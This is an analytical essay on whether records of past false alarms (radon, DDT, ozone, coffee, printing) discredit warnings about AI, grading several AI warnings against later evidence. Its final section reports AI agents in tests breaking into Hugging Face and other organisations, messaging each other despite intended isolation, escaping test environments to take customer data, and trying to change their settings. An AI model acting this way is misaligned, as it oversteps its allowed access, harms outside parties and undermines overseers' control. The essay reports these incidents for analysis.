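In 2013, Gelman wrote that he liked the general approach but called the execution "disturbingly flawed". He looked up the two alarms he knew something about, power lines and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Both had a score of −1. He thought most scientists now believed that power lines have no effect on cancer, so that score should be 0. A −1 for radon would mean that breathing it at home prevents cancer, which few researchers believe.

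He also disputed the claim of major government intervention on radon, since the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) mostly advises people to test their houses and fix those with high levels. He saw no clear case that this advice had done harm. He doubted that either risk was comparable to climate change, because each threatened a limited number of people, though he allowed that people might learn something about large risks from small ones.

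Correcting the score for power lines from −1 to 0 still leaves no forecast rated accurate. Radon is a more serious problem for the study, because one of Gelman's commenters argued that it deserved a +1. In 2005 Sarah Darby and colleagues pooled 13 European studies and found that lung cancer became more common as radon levels in ordinary homes rose. That supports the commenter, at least on whether the hazard exists.

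Gelman suggested that the authors scrap the project and start again. Neither author replied in the comments under his post. In 2014 they repeated the totals without citing him, though they invited others to submit ratings. They also described the effect of radon in homes as "small, or non-existent", which is a 0 on their own scale.

The two authors should not have done all the scoring themselves. They wrote in *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm* (Armstrong, Green and Soon, 2011) that they had concluded the climate alarm came from "an anti-scientific political movement" before they turned to the analogies. In their testimony they called the scores preliminary and expected them to change once outside experts had rated the cases, but the totals were the same three years later.

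### What they counted as false

Some of the verdicts are wrong. Green and Armstrong write that there is no scientific evidence that lead from car exhausts did harm in practice, despite decades of research linking children's lead levels to lower IQ. They attribute the 1985 alarm over listeria, a bacterium in soft cheese, largely to better detection, but an outbreak in California that year killed about 50 people, counting stillbirths. They think salmonella has probably never been present inside eggs, though infected hens can pass it into the egg before the shell forms.

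Other verdicts follow from an unusually broad meaning of "false". Green (2011), in a newspaper column, *Warnings too vivid to be true*, explained that an alarm also counted as false if the remedy did much more harm than the problem, so a warning about a real hazard could be a false alarm. The verdict then depends on the estimated harm from the policy, which is often the least reliable estimate available. For DDT, the authors blame the ban for millions of deaths from malaria. But the American ban of 1972 did not stop other countries from spraying houses against mosquitoes, and the later international treaty on DDT explicitly allows such spraying. Some countries did give up DDT under pressure from donors, and malaria probably rose in a few of them, but mosquitoes were also becoming resistant to it.

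*Past Alarmism and the Future of Manmade Global Warming* (PJ Media, 2011) gives a similar account of power lines. It reports that the US government adopted exposure limits and other rules costing $1 billion a year. But the US has no federal limit on fields from power lines in homes, though a few states have set their own.

### The same alarms in other reviews

At least five of the 26 alarms also appear among the 88 accusations of needless regulation that Hansen and Tickner sorted. The table's verdict on power lines comes from a summary of their work by Cambridge Network, a business association.

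| Alarm | Green and Armstrong | Hansen and Tickner | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid rain | Little damage to nature, none to people | Real risk | How much damage counts |
| Second-hand smoke | No serious harm | Real for lung cancer, undecided for hearing, too narrowly defined for breast cancer | Which studies to trust |
| Power lines | No effect on health | Undecided | How much evidence of safety is enough |
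| Mad cow disease in people | Few deaths, link to beef unconfirmed | Undecided | Whether to score the forecast or the hazard |
| Fluoridated water | No ill effects at the usual dose | Alarm without regulation | Whether a false positive requires regulation |

Mazur's 31 warnings also cover asbestos, DDT, mercury and fluoridation, but the reviewers didn't necessarily test the same claims about them. The warnings about mercury in Mazur's period came after a Japanese chemical factory had poisoned more than 2,000 people around Minamata Bay. Green and Armstrong tested a 2004 estimate by an EPA employee that 630,000 American babies a year were at risk of brain damage. Green objects that "at risk" meant only that the mother's blood mercury exceeded an official limit, as it does in 74% of Japanese women of childbearing age. He has a point, since the limit includes a tenfold safety margin and exceeding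 it doesn't mean that damage is expected. The estimate was easy to misread as a forecast of 630,000 injured children, but that doesn't mean mercury in fish is harmless at every dose.

For asbestos, they tested a forecast that tiny exposures would kill millions of people in the general population. They accept that some workers who handled asbestos for long periods got lung cancer more often. For mad cow disease, they tested a forecast of ten million deaths by 2010, though the worst projection described earlier was up to 136,000 deaths in Britain. Testing the most extreme forecast anyone made reliably produces a low score for accuracy.

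At least nine of the 26 alarms (35%) were about real hazards: lead, asbestos, the ozone layer, second-hand smoke, acid rain, radon, mad cow disease, listeria and salmonella. Counting every real hazard as a success is a lenient test, open to the objection Cox made about the 88 cases. The score of zero is based instead on whether the predicted catastrophe arrived. It would be useful evidence about inflated warnings if the authors had systematically recorded what most experts predicted and what the evidence supported at the time, but they didn't.

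### Warnings that prevent the harm

Most warnings predict harm only if people carry on as they are. Once governments act, nobody can observe what would have happened if they hadn't. Suppose ten warnings each correctly predict 1,000 deaths if nobody acts, and action prevents 95% of those deaths. Fifty people die in each case, and a reviewer who looks only at the outcome could score all ten forecasts as 0, "minor effect". Governments acted on 23 of the 26 alarms, so this problem could affect nearly the whole list.

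Green and Armstrong avoid it by judging that none of the 23 interventions worked. This is very hard to believe for the ozone layer. CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%. Two years later governments agreed to limit CFCs, and they then phased them out. Green and Armstrong object that the sea gives off 400 times as much chlorine as CFCs did at their peak. But rain washes sea salt out of the lower air, whereas CFCs don't dissolve in rain and last long enough to reach the ozone layer.

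In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. This result is only simulated, and production might have grown more slowly, but measurements fit it. Chlorine in the upper atmosphere peaked in the late 1990s and has fallen since, and the ozone hole has begun to recover. Someone who looked only at today's skin cancer figures would see no catastrophe and might conclude there had never been a danger.

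Acid rain is a more mixed case. The American research programme found most forests healthy, but Hansen and Tickner report that it warned in 1996 that damage might spread unless pollution fell. Pollution did fall, and American power stations now emit over 90% less sulphur dioxide than in 1990. However, the programme had found little forest damage by 1990, before the biggest cuts, so prevention can't be the main reason forecasts of widespread forest death failed.

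People who made a bad forecast can always claim that their warning averted the disaster, so the claim needs checking. Sometimes the remedy provides a test. After manufacturers removed thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, from childhood vaccines, autism diagnoses kept rising, which they shouldn't have done if thimerosal had been an important cause. The wording of the forecast can also settle the question. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. Better harvests don't excuse that forecast, because he had said that no such effort would be enough.

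A correct warning that people heeded in time could still get onto Green and Armstrong's list, but only as a failure.

### The forecast for the climate

Separately from the analogies, Green and Armstrong forecast in 2014 that average global temperatures would stay within half a degree Celsius of the 2013 level for the next hundred years. They asked readers to judge the forecast by the satellite record kept at the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH), which measures the lower atmosphere.

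That record already counts against the forecast. *UAH v6.1 Global Temperature Update for October, 2025* (Spencer, 2025) lists temperatures 0.80°C to 0.88°C above the 1991–2020 average for the first three months of 2024. The year 2013 had been close to that average, so 2024 broke out of the band after 11 years. El Niño, a natural warm spell, contributed, and temperatures have since fallen back. *UAH v6.1 Global Temperature Update for May, 2026* (Spencer, 2026) gives 0.39°C for April and 0.53°C for May. But the record shows a warming trend of 0.16°C a decade since 1979. At that rate, even an ordinary year would be half a degree warmer than 2013 by the mid-2040s, almost 70 years before the forecast ends.

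The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, concluded in 2021 that humans have unequivocally warmed the planet. The World Meteorological Organization estimated that 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than the late 19th century. Warming may also have sped up. Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf removed the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun from the data and found that temperatures rose faster after 2015 than in any earlier ten-year period since 1945, according to their abstract, which a reader quotes on Skeptical Science.

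Green and Armstrong's main evidence for "no change" was a test on the years 1851 to 1975. They assumed that the IPCC's forecast of 0.3°C of warming a decade should have held in those years, and found that its long-range errors were about eight times as large as those of a no-change forecast. But carbon dioxide rose by only about 0.1% a year then, compared with roughly 0.6% a year recently, so nobody should have expected the same rate of warming.

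They had a better case against the size of the forecast. In 1990 the IPCC forecast warming of 0.3°C a decade, which is 0.14°C more than the satellite trend. A forecast of no change does almost as well, missing the trend by 0.16°C. But surface thermometers show warming of about 0.2°C a decade since the 1970s, which is closer to the IPCC's 1990 forecast than to no change and matches what the IPCC predicted in 2007 for the following two decades.

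## The argument that past alarms discredit warnings about AI

Green and Armstrong used 26 past alarms to dismiss the alarm over climate change. People who doubt the dangers of AI often make the same argument less formally. They list failed predictions of disaster and conclude that warnings about AI deserve less weight.

### A century of predicted collapses

Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry, makes the argument carefully in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026). He dates the first popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation to the years after the First World War. Trains, factories and electric lights had already changed daily life without causing any such fear, and the worry that coal would run out had not spread beyond intellectuals. After 1918, writers and politicians across the West expected another war to destroy civilisation. In 1932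 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mostly through attacks from the air. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people, which Landau-Taylor puts at roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War three centuries earlier.

Other alarms followed, over radioactive fallout, famine, exhausted mines, pollution, "nuclear winter" (soot from burning cities blocking the sun and ruining harvests), a planet too hot to live on and, most recently, AI.

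Landau-Taylor thinks these alarms follow much the same course. Theorists work out, usually correctly, that an extreme version of some process would be fatal. Some then describe how it could happen within a decade or two, using weaker assumptions but stating their caveats. Activists, journalists and novelists drop the caveats. After 20 or 30 years most people lose interest, though nobody has refuted the original argument.

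He accepts that technology may destroy civilisation one day and that its destructive power keeps growing, and he does not conclude that AI is safe. He wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits. He argues that the public has such an appetite for apocalyptic stories that it accepts them despite large gaps in the reasoning, so a warning's popularity and famous backers should count for little. If a powerful new technology would attract an apocalyptic alarm whether or not it was dangerous, the alarm is weak evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. This is a much better argument than saying that the warnings are wrong now because earlier ones were wrong.

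It still depends on the earlier alarms having been false, and several of them were never tested.

| Alarm | What happened | Evidence against people who warn? |
|---|---|---|
| The next war will end European civilisation | The war came and civilisation survived | Yes |
| Nuclear war will kill nearly everyone | No nuclear war since 1945 | Untested |
| Overpopulation will starve hundreds of millions in the 1970s | It didn't | Yes |
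| Growth will exhaust resources and poison the planet | Wealthy countries cut pollution, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) gave growth up to a century to end | Partly prevented, partly not yet due |
| Warming will make the planet uninhabitable | Warming continues, well short of that | Against popularisers more than scientists |

The nuclear warnings were mostly conditional, and the condition was never met. Landau-Taylor answers that the theory of nuclear winter has failed some partial tests. Smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells did not rise into the stratosphere in 1991, and smoke from Canadian wildfires reached it in 2017 but cleared faster than the models predicted. But the wildfires also confirmed that smoke warmed by the sun can climb that high, which the theory requires, so it would be fairer to call the theory undecided.

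His list also leaves out the major technologies that nobody expected to end the world. Railways, by his own account, caused no such fear, and neither did antibiotics or container ships. These belong in the cell for justified silence. The more of them there are, the less plausible it is that people raise this alarm over everything.

Landau-Taylor complains that experts on AI "just kind of feel a vibe that it's happening soon". But he gives no technical argument for his own judgment that the technology of 2026 "does not seem especially close" to destroying civilisation, and by the standard he sets for others, he needs one.

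Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* uses a narrower set of past alarms, those about thinking machines. The novelist Samuel Butler warned of such machines in the 19th century and the mathematician Norbert Wiener in the 20th, and neither prophecy came true. These cases are closer to AI than alarms about famine or fallout. However, neither man had seen a machine of the kind he feared, and their warnings had no deadline, so the fact that they haven't come true yet does little to refute them.

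### Coffee, printing and encryption

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist, has compared fears of AI doom with old fears about coffee, according to the blogger Algon33's *The Doomers Were Right* (2025). At the VivaTech trade fair in Paris, he compared them with resistance to the printing press. According to The French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had resisted a technology that went on to bring mass literacy, the Enlightenment and the end of feudalism.

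LeCun made the comparison with printing to argue against restrictions on AI models, and TechCentral.ie quotes him as saying "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." The comparison is reasonable for that purpose, but it is weak evidence about extinction, because the opponents of printing did not predict that it would kill everyone. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* describes a Venetian critic, de Strata, who complained that cheap printing was teaching young girls sinfulness from Ovid. The city did not ban the press and girls went on reading Ovid, so de Strata was right about what printing would do, though few people now share his horror.

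Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan draw a more limited lesson from history in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of an American bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it always have a way to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

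Kapoor and Narayanan conclude only that governments should not resort to extraordinary restrictions by default. They agree that people could misuse AI to do serious harm, and they mention an opposing case, in which terrorism with dynamite led Americans to accept a lasting increase in surveillance. The government was also right that criminals would use encryption, but the proposed remedy would have been too burdensome. In terms of the threshold for acting, C / L, the encryption case is evidence that officials underestimate the burden of acting (C), not that people who warn overestimate the probability of harm (p).

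### What the examples would have to show

Scott Alexander answered the coffee comparison on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2024. He argued that one mistaken fear shows only that fears are sometimes mistaken, which everyone already knew. He listed dangers that people worried about too little, including tobacco, leaded petrol and the addictive painkiller OxyContin, and asked how anyone knows that AI is more like coffee than like those.

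He considers whether the example might be meant to remind people of a general pattern. That would work only if someone had first shown that needless panics outnumber ignored dangers, which he places "somewhere between 'nobody has done it' and 'impossible in principle'". He admits that demanding such proof would rule out most ordinary argument. Someone can always answer "people worry too much about new things" with "people ignore problems that are frightening or expensive to fix", and deciding which bias is larger is the same unsolved problem.

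Alexander finds the same fault in an argument from his own side. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. Alexander had liked this story as a lesson in humility about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But Rutherford's mistake doesn't show that superintelligence is possible, just as the false alarm about coffee doesn't show that superintelligence is harmless.

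Alexander adds that an example somebody went looking for tells a listener almost nothing, while one drawn at random would tell a little more.

The reviews of past warnings attempted a limited version of this task, so "nobody has done it" is too strong. Mazur came closest, because he took his cases from a list compiled while scientists were still arguing about many of them. But his cases were health warnings, not predictions that civilisation would end.

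Alexander's "ignored dangers" also mix correct warnings that people disregarded with hazards that nobody noticed in time. Only the warnings help a listener decide whether to believe a new one.

### Mocked predictions that came true

Algon33 replies to the sceptics by disputing their examples. Machines did put textile workers out of work. Books reduced people's ability to recite long poems from memory, roughly as Socrates had feared. Coffee houses helped to overturn the social order. Charles II of England ordered them to close in December 1675 because he thought they bred sedition, but withdrew the order within two weeks after protests. Alexander notes that people later used coffee houses to organise the French Revolution and the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which drove out Charles's brother.

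Some of the examples are better supported than others. The fate of hand-loom weavers is well documented, but Algon33 offers no evidence that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. In other cases, whether the warning proved right depends on one's values. A king who lost his throne would say the warning about coffee houses was right, while a citizen who gained a stronger parliament might see no harm.

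Algon33 concedes that the predictions were not entirely correct, that the people who made them often missed the benefits, and that most of the changes were worth having. On that account, many of the mocked predictions exaggerated real effects. This helps to answer the charge that past worriers imagined those effects, but not the charge that they exaggerated them.

Commenters on the essay objected that it picked favourable cases, and they listed false alarms such as repeated predictions of the Rapture and the fear that Dungeons & Dragons would turn children to Satanism. One pointed out that sceptics claim people are biased towards overestimating the threat from new things, not that new things never do harm, and that only an unbiased collection of cases could test this. Another wrote that predictions of social decline are different from predictions of apocalypse, and that the essay had defended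 only the first. This last objection is a good one, and it applies equally to the coffee comparison that the essay was answering.

The commenters disagreed about the "millennium bug", the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. Programmers had spent years repairing software. One commenter had heard that countries which did little also had few problems, which would suggest that people had exaggerated the danger. Others answered that those countries had fewer computers or used software that Western companies had already fixed. Engineers could check this warning in advance by setting a computer's clock to the last second of 1999 and waiting, but few warnings can be tested so easily.

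### No reference class for extinction

People who argue over examples assume that some past cases are similar enough to AI to be informative. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is not true for human extinction in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024). They describe three ways to justify a probability. Insurers count similar past events, such as car accidents. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact by combining counts of small ones with a physical model. Anyone with neither similar past events nor a reliable model has to rely on personal judgment.

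Forecasters have tried to estimate the chance of extinction by AI by comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. So the published estimates are personal judgments, and they differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median forecaster with a strong record gave 0.38%.

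A good record on other questions can't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a figure below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. With a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that this person did worse than someone who always gave the true probability.

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, used reference classes anyway to estimate the chance of extinction by 2070. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes. He takes this as a reason for concern that does not rest on speculation. But the highest estimate is more than 1,600 times the lowest, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that the analyst's choice of class largely determines the answer.

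If they are right, a sceptic who puts the risk from AI near zero because earlier apocalypses failed to arrive has no more of a base rate to cite than someone who puts it at 10%. If the industrial revolution is too unlike AI to inform the estimate, so are cobalt bombs and coffee. Aryeh Englander made a related point in a comment on the essay in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. He wrote that uncertainty cuts both ways, and asked how they could be confident that restricting AI was unnecessary and likely to increase the risk.

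Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipated this in a footnote. They accept that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but say that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

The sceptic can reply that the record is evidence about people who predict disaster, not about what AI will do. This argument requires only that today's warners resemble earlier ones, and it is probably the best use of Landau-Taylor's history. But someone who considers a warning worthless as evidence should return to the estimate of the risk they would have made without it. To go lower, they would need to show that people warn about harmless technologies more often than about dangerous ones, which nobody has shown. A person who ignores every warning about AI therefore still needs some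 other reason to think it safe.

### What survivors can observe

The record of human extinction warnings can't include one that came true, because nobody would be left to record it. Suppose that people on each of 1,000 planets receive ten such warnings in turn. On 500 planets, the dangers are all imaginary. On the other 500, each danger has a 10% chance of killing everyone. About 174 of the dangerous planets survive all ten (0.9¹⁰ is about 35%). Historians on these planets find the same record as historians on the safe ones, ten warnings and no extinction, and could make the same argument that the warnings were false.

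Anyone who looks back will find that no extinction warning has come true, however dangerous the past was. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used the term "anthropic shadow" for a wider version of this effect, in which people cannot find in their own past any disaster that would have prevented them from existing.

The effect doesn't make extinction warnings any more likely to be true, because the safe planets have the same record. Survival may even be mild evidence of safety. Of the 674 surviving planets, 74% are safe, compared with 50% at the start. If each danger had carried a 1% risk instead, about 452 dangerous planets would have survived, and the safe share would have risen only to about 53%. By this reasoning, ten failed warnings are some evidence against large risks and almost none against small ones. Philosophers disagree about whether people may treat their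 own survival as evidence in this way, and those who think they may not would reject even this mild reassurance.

The effect also doesn't excuse most of the failures on Landau-Taylor's list. Baldwin predicted the end of European civilisation and Ehrlich predicted hundreds of millions of deaths, and in either case many people would have lived to confirm it. Survivors and outsiders described the fall of the Aztec and Inca empires, for example. Only a prediction that everyone will die is impossible to confirm afterwards, and even then people can often check the earlier steps, such as whether AI systems deceive the people testing them.

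### No hazard, an overstated hazard, or a motive to overstate

The argument from past alarms often conflates three claims: that AI does not pose the hazard warned of, that people overstate the hazard, and that those who warn have motives to overstate it. Yann LeCun has made versions of all three. He called fears of extinction "preposterous", according to TIME's *Yann LeCun*. *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* (Angelo, 2026) reports his view that predictions of mass unemployment are wrong because AI is not qualitatively different from earlier technological revolutions. He added that the chief executives who make such predictions have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell".

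To show that AI poses no hazard, a sceptic has to argue about AI itself. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies would try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that badly misread its instructions would fail early. But they still call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does great harm by pursuing goals its makers did not intend, a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle it. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, disputes that such risks can be put in a separate category.

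A separate charge is that the warnings are exaggerated. Landau-Taylor's history suggests that exaggeration may enter as a theorist's claims make their way into newspapers. For example, the scenario *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely single year for human-level AI and explained in a footnote that the median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032, but many readers took it as a prediction that AI would destroy humanity in 2027. A critic of the popular version may therefore be right that the warning was exaggerated but wrong to blame the people who first made it.

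A separate argument concerns the motives of those who give warnings. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, accuses the leading companies of "doom trolling" and says that they could promote useful products without it. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, distinguishes people who sincerely fear extinction from those who gain by spreading alarm, including companies that want to advertise the power of their technology or obtain favourable regulation. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to give a person's warning less weight, but it does not change the hazard itself.

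AI companies' motive is also less clear than in the older cases. The makers of asbestos and leaded petrol protected their sales by denying danger. An AI company that warns of danger may impress investors, but it also gives governments a reason to regulate it. LeCun has interests too, since he left Meta to start an AI company that strict rules could hurt. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, warn of extinction although neither runs a company that sells AI models.

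## Warnings about AI that can already be checked

People have been warning about AI long enough that some of their claims can now be checked against what happened. Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of these warnings and how they turned out. Databases of AI incidents list thousands of harms and near misses, but because they record incidents rather than warnings, they leave out every warning that wasn't followed by an incident.

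Each edition of the annual State of AI Report makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the report's editors judged 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. But these predictions are about AI in general, not just warnings, and the people who made them also graded them.

A single warning can still be judged if a dated text makes a specific claim and evidence has come in since. The claim is then borne out, not borne out or, if the evidence doesn't settle it, undecided. The table applies this rule to six well-known warnings, the first of which contains two claims.

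| Claim | Year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People will misuse the language model GPT-2 | 2019 | Not borne out |
| People will misuse later, better language models more | 2019 | Borne out |
| Deepfakes will swamp the 2024 elections | 2023 | Not borne out |
| Within two to three years, AI may enable many more people to carry out biological attacks | 2023 | Undecided |
| AI systems with goals will break into other machines unasked | 2008 | Borne out |
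| AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years | 2025 | Undecided |
| Machines will take control from humans | 1951 | Undecided |

These cases were hand-picked, and the outcomes of several were already fairly clear, so a percentage calculated from them would be meaningless.

A warning about AI can prove false for one generation of models and true for the next. Anyone whose warning proved false can therefore easily say that it applies to later models, but that claim should count only if they made it when they gave the warning.

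### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2, a language model (a program that learns to write by predicting the next word in a text). OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four feared misuses: misleading news, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and spam and phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords or money). OpenAI released only a much smaller version and said it wasn't sure this was the right decision. The full model wrote a reasonable passage only about half the time, even on familiar subjects.

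Jeremy Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that many academic researchers thought OpenAI had no reason to withhold the model except to attract media attention. EFF, a digital-rights group, criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Howard himself was more worried than OpenAI. He told The Verge, a technology website, that people now had the technology to fill the web with plausible prose that would "drown out all other speech".

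Nine months later OpenAI released the full model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers had demonstrated that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but this was not actual misuse. The delay probably doesn't explain the lack of harm, because other groups had released larger models by then and anyone could download GPT-2 afterwards. The warning about GPT-2 did not come true, and Howard's version of it was exaggerated.

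In August 2019 OpenAI also warned that the problems of large models would grow over time, and in November it added that misuse would become more likely as the text became more coherent. OpenAI was right. In May 2024 the company said it had stopped five covert influence campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that were using its models. By May 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had counted more than 1,200 unreliable sites filled mostly with AI-written articles. In an experiment that Fred Heiding and colleagues published in 2024, 54% of people clicked a link in phishing emails written by AI, the same share as for emails written by human experts. The size of the harm is less clear. OpenAI said its models had not noticeably enlarged the audience of any of the five campaigns.

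### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

In December 2023 the Associated Press quoted Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, on the coming American election. "I expect a tsunami of misinformation," he said, adding that he couldn't prove it and hoped to be wrong. A month later the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because many elections were due and AI could be used to make deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings.

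Two days before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. But Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1% of the political misinformation its fact-checkers had identified around that year's major elections. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They thought people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

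Meta has an interest in a low figure, and fact-checkers can't count fakes that fool them. Prevention may also have helped a little, since ChatGPT refused about 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the vote. But many other image generators had looser rules, and if deepfakes had been widespread, someone would probably have noticed. The claim about 2024 was not borne out, but the same can't be assumed of later elections, when fakes are cheaper and more convincing.

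### Help for novices in biology

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI could already supply some of the knowledge needed for a biological attack. He saw a substantial risk that within two to three years, so by July 2026 at the latest, it would supply the rest and enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test so far of whether AI helps novices do the laboratory work involved in making a virus. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, who worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the usual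 filters on dangerous biology. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without AI. The pooled results suggest that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. So AI probably helped, but is unlikely to have helped a great deal. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

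Biologists and forecasters with strong records had expected 27% of people with AI and 12% of the others to complete the trial's core sequence. They greatly overestimated the novices in both groups. But their forecast that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25 is within the trial's margin of error, so the trial doesn't show that they exaggerated the help from AI.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. They simplified some tasks and supplied the materials, and newer models are more capable. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel weapons. A developer's assessment of well-resourced attackers is weak evidence about novices, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices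 using 2026 models. The evidence does not support a claim that mid-2025 models greatly helped novices. But Amodei's warning also covered the following year, and it concerned what AI could do rather than whether anyone would attack. It therefore remains undecided, even though his deadline has passed without a publicly known attack of this kind.

### Agents that attack real systems

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without special precautions. He wrote that it "will try to break into other machines and make copies of itself", because extra resources are useful for almost any goal. For many years no AI system was capable enough for anyone to test this.

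In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills in what it thought was a closed environment. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI, investigated and found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). No person had ordered the attack; the agents were trying to succeed at the test.

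The agents' attack on an outside company fits Omohundro's explanation well, since it was a means to a goal that OpenAI had set. It is less surprising than a chess robot turning to burglary, because the test itself called for hacking. The attack is also not evidence for or against his other claims, such as that an AI system would resist being switched off.

Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that models from Google, Meta and Anthropic also gained unauthorised access to real systems. Those companies blamed test environments accidentally left connected to the internet. These cases support the warning less strongly, because a model that mistakes a real company for a practice target hasn't knowingly gone beyond its task.

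By the start of October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, though Hugging Face remained the most severe case, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. The software company WorkOS traced a breach of its own to a security researcher's agent that had escaped its test environment (*Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*, 2026). The agent obtained customer data, which the researcher reports having deleted.

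*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That number should be compared with the number of test runs. Many of the incidents come from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, which companies run hundreds of thousands of times, according to a Russian article, *OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют уже десятки тысяч инцидентов с поведением ИИ-моделей* (2026). In tests without the normal safeguards, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its closed environment or change its settings in 1.5% of runs, and Anthropic rated every case as minor. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 incidents. Most of the known incidents did no real damage.

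Criminals and spies also deliberately use AI agents for attacks. The agent that reached WorkOS ran on ARTEX, a free tool for testing a system's defences. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), one group linked to China used the same tool against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a person directing it at key points. These attacks confirm the separate warning that people would misuse AI.

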